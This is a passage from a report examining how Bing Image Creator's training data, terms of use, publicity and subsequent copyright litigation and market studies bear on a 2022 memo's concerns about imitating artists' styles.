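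The memo's question about consent also applies to the training data. According to Microsoft's *Data Summary for MAI-Image-2.6 / 2.6-Flash* (2026), the company used more than a billion images. It licensed some, obtained others through confidential deals, and collected others from the web between February 2024 and May 2026. It acknowledged that the data included material protected by copyright, trademark or patent.

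Microsoft says it leaves out paywalled pages and sites that have opted out of training. One way to opt out is a robots.txt file, in which a website's owner tells automated collectors which pages to avoid. This gives artists more control than the memo described in 2022, but mainly those who run their own websites. Much of the material came from a few large social platforms and image hosts, where the platform controls the robots.txt file. Artists also can't control copies that fans or shops post elsewhere.

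Microsoft collected the images with Bingbot, the same program that gathers pages for its search engine, so an artist who blocks Bingbot completely may also disappear from Bing's search results. Microsoft says Bingbot also obeys more specific instructions in a page's code, which can allow one use and block the other, but the artist has to know that they exist.

Microsoft had other AI models write new captions for many of the training images, which might weaken style imitation because a model describing a painting of a dragon will often leave out who painted it. But Microsoft also collected the descriptions that websites attach to their images, the kind that had made Greg Rutkowski's pictures so easy to label. Someone would have to test the model with artists' names to find out which effect is stronger.

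### Rights and legal risk for users

At first, Microsoft's terms were stricter than OpenAI's about how users could use their images. Microsoft's *Bing Conversational Experiences and Image Creator Terms*, written when the Bing chatbot still had a waitlist, allowed use only for a "personal, non-commercial purpose". OpenAI had allowed commercial use of DALL-E images since July 2022.

The limit gave artists some protection in theory. A publisher that put a free Bing imitation on a book cover would have broken the terms, but an artist would have struggled to find out where the picture came from. The April 2026 version of Microsoft's *Bing Image Creator and Bing Video Creator Terms of Use* no longer included the limit.

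In both versions Microsoft said it "does not claim ownership" of the pictures. This is more cautious than OpenAI's notice promising users "full ownership rights", the phrase the memo objected to. Microsoft gives up its own claim but does not assure users that nobody else has one. That fits the memo's concern about ownership, but it is also ordinary legal caution, and there is no evidence that the memo influenced the wording.

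Both versions of the terms also leave users with much of the legal risk. Microsoft does not guarantee that a picture is free of other people's rights, and users must indemnify the company, which means covering its losses and legal fees from claims over their use of the tool. If somebody sells posters made with an artist's name in the prompt, and the artist sues both the seller and Microsoft, Microsoft could ask the seller to pay its legal fees. This became more important when Microsoft removed the non-commercial limit, because pictures for sale are more likely to attract a claim.

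In September 2023 Microsoft promised to defend customers of its commercial Copilot products if they were sued for copyright infringement over what the products generated. It would also pay any resulting judgment or settlement, provided the customer had used the built-in safeguards and had not tried to infringe. Microsoft later extended the promise to companies building on OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud service. The promise does not cover the free Bing Image Creator, whose users might have to pay Microsoft's legal costs, even over pictures similar to those a business customer makes with a covered product.

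### Bad publicity in 2023 and 2024

The memo had predicted that complaints from artists would damage Microsoft's brand. Bing Image Creator attracted bad publicity after the move to DALL-E 3, but much of it was about other things. In early October 2023, users made pictures of Mickey Mouse hijacking a plane on 11 September 2001. Bellingcat's *The Folly of DALL-E* (2023) reported that 4chan users were making racist propaganda with the tool and that a guide to doing so had spread widely. It counted 254 posts linking to Image Creator on one 4chan message board in the first days of October.

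After Microsoft tightened the filters, some users complained that they were too strict. PetaPixel's *Bing DALL-E 3 Users Left Frustrated Because of ‘Microsoft’s Censorship’* (2023) described users who could no longer make inoffensive pictures, including one who was reportedly locked out after asking for a cat in a cowboy hat and boots. A name block would have added to this frustration, which may be one reason Microsoft was reluctant to adopt it.

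In November 2023 people used the tool to make imitation Disney and Pixar film posters, often starring their pets and sometimes carrying the Disney logo. Microsoft blocked the word "Disney" in prompts for a time. The memo had proposed this kind of block for artists, but an individual illustrator with the same complaint had to use the opt-out request. The Disney block suggests Microsoft was willing to refuse a popular name when the commercial and legal risk seemed high enough.

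In March 2024, Shane Jones, a Microsoft engineer, wrote to the US Federal Trade Commission and to Microsoft's board that the image generator, then called Copilot Designer, could produce violent and sexualised pictures as well as copyrighted characters. He said he had repeatedly urged the company to withdraw it until it had better safeguards. His warnings support the memo's general view that the tool could embarrass Microsoft. But they are only weak evidence for the specific prediction that imitating living artists would hurt the brand, because his main concern was harmful content.

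## What courts and market studies have shown since 2023

### Why copyright leaves style alone

Visual artists sued several AI companies in January 2023, less than three months after Bing Image Creator's preview began. Their case was difficult because copyright protects particular works but generally not style. Section 102(b) of the US Copyright Act excludes ideas, methods and concepts from protection. A painter who depicts dragons at dusk in thick, warm strokes can stop others from copying those paintings, but not from painting new dragons at dusk in the same manner. To win, the painter has to show that a rival copied protected parts of a particular work and that the result is substantially similar to it.

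The usual justification for not letting artists own a style is that they learn from one another, and ownership would let the first artist to use a style charge everyone who used it later. This argument is good for human painters but weaker for image generators, because the rule developed when imitating an artist well took years of practice, which limited how many imitators each artist had.

Judges sometimes give style some weight. In 1987 a New York court held that the poster for the film *Moscow on the Hudson* infringed Saul Steinberg's *New Yorker* cover, which showed Manhattan with the rest of the world shrunk behind it. The judge treated style as part of the cover's expression, but the poster had also copied details of the buildings and the lettering. A picture generated from only an artist's name and a medium often won't share such details with any particular work. A freelance artist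 had the same problem in July 2026, when a judge dismissed his claims that Hachette had used AI to derive the covers of Sandra Brown's novels from his artwork. He had not shown substantial similarity, according to Law360's *Hachette Gets AI Book Cover IP Claims Tossed, For Now*.

In July 2024, the US Copyright Office considered artistic style in the first part of its report on AI, which was mainly about digital copies of people's faces and voices. The Office took the artists' complaints seriously but recommended against including style in a new federal law. It added that artists might still have a claim if an imitation reproduced protected parts of a particular work, or if a developer had trained a model on their work in order to imitate them.

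The part on training, which the Office released in a pre-publication version in May 2025, was more favourable to artists. Training involves copying, so a developer without permission usually relies on fair use, a defence that weighs the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, the amount copied and the effect on the market. The Office thought some training would qualify, but it was doubtful about commercial models trained on huge numbers of works that then produce competing material, including pictures in a similar style.

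This theory, known as market dilution, is the closest copyright law has come to the memo's worry about livelihoods. The Office's view does not bind judges, and the first two to consider the theory disagreed with each other. Fenwick's *Two Federal Courts Rule That Reproduction of Books to Train LLMs Is* reports on both cases, which concerned books and were decided in 2025. The judge in Anthropic's case rejected the argument that competition from non-infringing AI output counts as harm, while the judge in Meta's case accepted it but found that the plaintiffs had not proved any such harm. Law360's *IP Notebook* still described the theory as unsettled in September 2026. Illustrators might be better placed than novelists to prove this harm, since a client can replace a commissioned picture with a generated one more easily than a reader can replace a particular novel.

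### Who owns a picture made from a prompt

The memo objected to the promise of full ownership. US law has since undermined that promise on different grounds, because most users probably have no copyright to own.

The Copyright Office explained in the second part of its report, published in January 2025, that typing a prompt, even a long one, does not normally give a person enough control over the picture to count as its author. In one of its examples, a user asked for a bespectacled cat in a robe, reading a newspaper and smoking a pipe, but the generator determined the cat's colouring, pose and expression. People can still have copyright in what they add themselves, for instance by editing the picture, arranging it with other pictures, or starting from their own drawing and keeping it visible in the result.

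*Thaler v. Perlmutter* was a simpler case because Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, had tried to register a picture with his AI system as its only author. A federal appeals court ruled against him in March 2025 because the Copyright Act requires a human author. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in March 2026 (Mills, 2026, *AI Copyright Law Shifts With Rulings and Settlements*), which left the ruling in place without endorsing it. The appeals court did not decide how much a person using an image generator must contribute to count as an author, so the Copyright Office's view of prompts has less legal authority than the rule that a machine can't be an author.

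Someone who types "Greg Rutkowski, painting" therefore almost certainly gets no US copyright in the result. This supports the memo's doubts about ownership, but it does little for Rutkowski, who doesn't own the picture either unless it copies one of his. Anyone may reuse it, so a publisher that wants exclusive rights to its book covers has some reason to keep hiring illustrators.

### Consent and the image lawsuits

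The team wrote in its memo that few artists had probably agreed to let their work be used in training. The courts hearing the image lawsuits have yet to establish whether developers needed that agreement.

*Andersen v. Stability AI* is the oldest of these cases. Sarah Andersen, Kelly McKernan and Karla Ortiz sued Stability AI, Midjourney and the art website DeviantArt. In October 2023 Judge William Orrick dismissed most of their claims. According to Perkins Coie, only Andersen's copyright claims survived, because she had registered some of her works with the Copyright Office. US law generally requires artists to register a work before suing over it, which is a serious obstacle for illustrators who post hundreds of pictures online and register none.

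The artists filed a revised complaint, and Rutkowski joined them. In August 2024 Orrick allowed the main copyright claims to proceed, including the theory that Stable Diffusion itself contains copies of the training images. He also allowed a claim against Midjourney over a list of thousands of artists whose styles, according to its chief executive, the generator could produce. The artists argued that using their names this way falsely suggested they endorsed the product. Of the claims in the case, this one is closest to the memo's concern about names in prompts. But it depends on how Midjourney promoted its product, so it would be harder to make against a company that only accepted the names its users typed.

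Both rulings decided only which claims could continue if the artists' allegations were true, not whether the companies had broken the law. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Summary judgment in UMG Recordings v. Suno pushed back* (2026), a post on a blog that tracks these cases, listed the next major hearing for 17 February 2027. At that hearing, Orrick is due to consider whether he can decide the case without a trial and whether the artists may represent a wider class.

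Getty Images, the photo agency, sued Stability AI in both Britain and the United States. The British case reached judgment first, in November 2025, but by then Getty had abandoned its two most relevant claims. It dropped the claim about training because it had no evidence that the training took place in Britain. It dropped the claim about generated pictures after Stability blocked the prompts that had produced them, according to SCL's *High Court issues eagerly-awaited judgment in Getty v Stability AI case*. According to the High Court's *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd*, the judge later had the court's order record that Getty had abandoned these claims, so that nobody could suggest she had ruled on them.

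Getty's main remaining claim was that Stable Diffusion was itself an "infringing copy" that Stability had brought into the UK. The judge rejected this because the model does not store the photographs. She did find limited trademark infringement in some generated pictures that carried Getty's watermarks, and she held Stability responsible rather than the user who typed the prompt. Getty got permission to appeal the "infringing copy" ruling and took it to the Court of Appeal in 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*.

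Unless the appeal changes this, a developer can train a model abroad without artists' consent and then offer it in Britain with little risk from this part of copyright law. Stability also shortened its trial by refusing certain prompts, after which the claim about pictures was abandoned. The name block that the memo proposed for artists' benefit can therefore also reduce a company's legal exposure.

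In the American case, Judge Trina Thompson refused in April 2026 to dismiss most of Getty's claims, according to AI Law Wiki's *News Getty Images Stability AI Ruling 2026* (2026). The trial is scheduled for January 2028, more than five years after the memo, according to the schedule reproduced in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Thompson sets scheduling order in Getty Images v. Stability AI* (2025).

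Disney and Universal sued Midjourney in June 2025, and Warner Bros. followed. The studios object to Midjourney training on their characters and delivering pictures of those characters to subscribers (Tushnet, 2026, *Midjourney can’t force Disney to disclose the prompts it used*). The court has not ruled on either claim. In June 2026 it refused to make the studios reveal how they use AI themselves, and Grant (2026) reported in *Midjourney strikes back* that Midjourney had asked for a review of that decision.

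The studios have an advantage over most illustrators because copyright can protect a distinctive character as well as individual drawings of it. A new picture of Darth Vader may therefore infringe even if it matches no existing frame. An illustrator known for a palette and a way of painting light has no comparable protection. If the studios won their claims about generated pictures, the ruling would help Disney much more than Rutkowski, although a win on their claims about training could help both.

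In July 2026 Midjourney also asked the judge to reject the claim that it had contributed to its users' infringement. It argued that a service is not liable merely because some people misuse it, according to MLex's *Midjourney moves for judgment against Disney, Warner's US copyright claims* (2026). If courts widely accept that argument, artists may have to pursue the people who typed the prompts. Microsoft's terms already leave much of the legal risk with those people.

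### Has any artist sued Microsoft over Bing Image Creator?

There is no sign of a suit against Microsoft over Bing Image Creator. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Copyright Suits v. AI Cos* (2026) lists 139 American cases up to 31 August 2026. Microsoft is a defendant in several, but most of these were brought by authors and newspapers, whose complaints are about text. The list gives only case names and does not cover other countries or private settlements, so there could still be a claim about the image generator.

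The closest case is a proposed class action that Austin Beaulier, a 3D artist in Los Angeles, filed in March 2026 over TRELLIS, a Microsoft system that generates 3D models. In the complaint, Milberg's *Beaulier v. Microsoft Corporation* (2026), he alleges that Microsoft trained TRELLIS on artists' models and released a dataset of about 500,000 of them without the creators' names and licence terms. He is suing under a law against removing such information, so he does not have to prove that any output resembles his work.

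*Microsoft Looks To Ax 3D Artist's Copyright Info AI Suit* (Adlin, 2026) reported that Microsoft asked the court in June to dismiss the case, arguing that Beaulier had not alleged that the company ever removed information from his content. A judge has already dismissed Beaulier's similar suit against Meta, though Beaulier may file it again. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Beaulier v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026), that judge found that converting every file to a new format in the same way was not "intentional" removal.

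The lack of a suit over Bing Image Creator is weak evidence that artists were content with it. In April 2024, Andersen and three other artists sued Google over its Imagen generator, according to Ballard Spahr (2024). Artists could search the public data behind Stable Diffusion for their own pictures, but OpenAI kept DALL-E's training data private, and the plaintiffs in the original Andersen suit did not sue OpenAI either. Microsoft was even further removed from the training until it began training its own models, because Bing Image Creator ran on DALL-E.

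### Artists' work and income

The Andersen plaintiffs alleged in their lawsuit that people were already selling pictures "in the style" of particular artists and taking commissions away from those artists, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Are AI Image Generators Stealing From Artists?*. The best measurements come from online marketplaces and cover AI images in general, rather than imitations of particular artists.

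In *Who Is AI Replacing?* (2024), Demirci, Hannane and Zhu studied more than a million job posts on a large freelancing platform between July 2021 and July 2023. They compared posts for work that AI could do with posts for work that still needed a lot of manual effort, before and after the new AI tools came out. After the image generators came out, posts for image-related work such as graphic design and 3D modelling fell by about 17% relative to the comparison group.

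The comparison matters because demand for freelancers was changing anyway as the pandemic receded, but it is valid only if both groups would otherwise have followed similar trends. The study counted advertised jobs, so it would miss lower fees for the same number of commissions, as well as changes in the work that many book and game illustrators find through agents or regular clients.

In *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment*, Hui, Reshef and Zhou (2024) studied freelancers' actual jobs and pay. Their main result was that writers' monthly jobs fell by 2% and their earnings by 5.2% after ChatGPT's release. They found similar effects for freelancers exposed to DALL-E 2 and Midjourney. A good record did not seem to protect freelancers, which casts doubt on the idea that established artists can rely on their reputations. But these are short-term effects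 on one platform, and the tools have improved a great deal since.

*Generative AI in Equilibrium* (Goldberg and Lam, 2025) examines a stock-image marketplace that had begun to accept AI-generated pictures. The number of images grew quickly and buyers purchased more, while some sellers who did not use AI left. Customers benefited from the wider choice. The market for pictures can therefore grow even as some artists' income falls.

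Surveys reach illustrators more directly but depend on their own judgement about why they lost work. The Society of Authors, a British trade union, surveyed its members in January 2024 and received 787 responses from writers, translators and illustrators. Of the illustrators, 26% said they had already lost work because of generative AI, and 37% said it had reduced the value of their income. Members who had lost work may have been more likely to respond, and clients who stop commissioning work rarely explain why. McKernan's case shows how hard it can be to identify the cause. Noveck and O'Brien (2023) reported that making a living from art had always been hard, and that the pandemic had made it harder before image generators became popular.

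None of these studies isolates the harm the memo described, in which people stop paying an artist because they can imitate that artist by name. An illustrator might also lose work to a generic AI picture made for a client who has never heard of them. To separate the two effects, researchers could compare the incomes of artists whose names are popular in prompts with those of similar artists whose names are not. Rutkowski's popularity in prompts is not enough to show that he lost income, because most people who typed his name would probably never have hired him.

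*Copying Style, Extracting Value* (Porquet, Wang and Chilton, 2025) examines individual styles. The researchers gave each of four illustrators a model adapted to their own work and interviewed them about the results. The illustrators thought the models had copied fragments of their styles but missed what unified them, though they found the copies of one another's work more successful. Clients may be as easily satisfied as the other illustrators were. The study makes it plausible that such models could replace illustrators, but with only four participants and no sales data, it doesn't show how often this happens.

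### Would the marketplace have paid artists?

Other companies have tried different ways of paying artists, and their experience suggests that artists might have earned little from the memo's marketplace.

Shutterstock, a stock image company that had supplied OpenAI with training pictures, announced its contributor fund in October 2022, the same month as Bing Image Creator's preview. It promised contributors a share of the revenue from such deals. Shutterstock earned $104 million from licensing to AI companies in 2023, but it had hundreds of millions of images, and contributors who compared their early payments reported less than one cent per image. At that rate, an illustrator with 500 pictures would get under $5, less than a single commission pays.

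Shutterstock's fund shows that a company could pay artists for training on their work in 2022, at least when they already had contracts with an agency. It is weaker evidence about the memo's proposal, because Shutterstock paid for pictures as data, and a famous artist's name earned nothing extra. In the proposed marketplace, prints and originals would have sold at ordinary prices, and a single sale could have brought an artist more than years of payments from the fund.

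Kapwing, a video-editing company, came closer to paying for style with Tess, which it launched in 2024. Participating artists let the company adapt an image model to their work, and when a customer chose an artist's style, that artist received half the revenue. But Kapwing built Tess on Stable Diffusion, so the artists whose work had trained the underlying model still received nothing. Tess also had to compete with free generators that accepted many of the same artists' names in prompts. Blocking those names in Bing would have removed that competition there, although users could still have gone to other generators.

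In June 2026 Getty agreed to let OpenAI display its images, a deal that resembles the memo's idea of showing existing work to people who want a picture. In *Why is the world's largest image library partnering with OpenAI?*, Gould (2026) raises the question of whether artists would be treated fairly. Getty already has the rights, the catalogue and the staff to negotiate, whereas Microsoft would have had to find thousands of independent artists and persuade them to join.

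Much larger payments have come from litigation. Anthropic, facing potential liability of more than $1 trillion, agreed to pay $1.5 billion to authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries, according to Bloomberg Government's *Disney’s Output Focus Puts Fresh Spin on AI Copyright Litigation*. That is about $3,000 per book. The settlement was over pirated copies, so it doesn't set a price for training on pictures that artists posted publicly, and it pays nothing for imitating a style.
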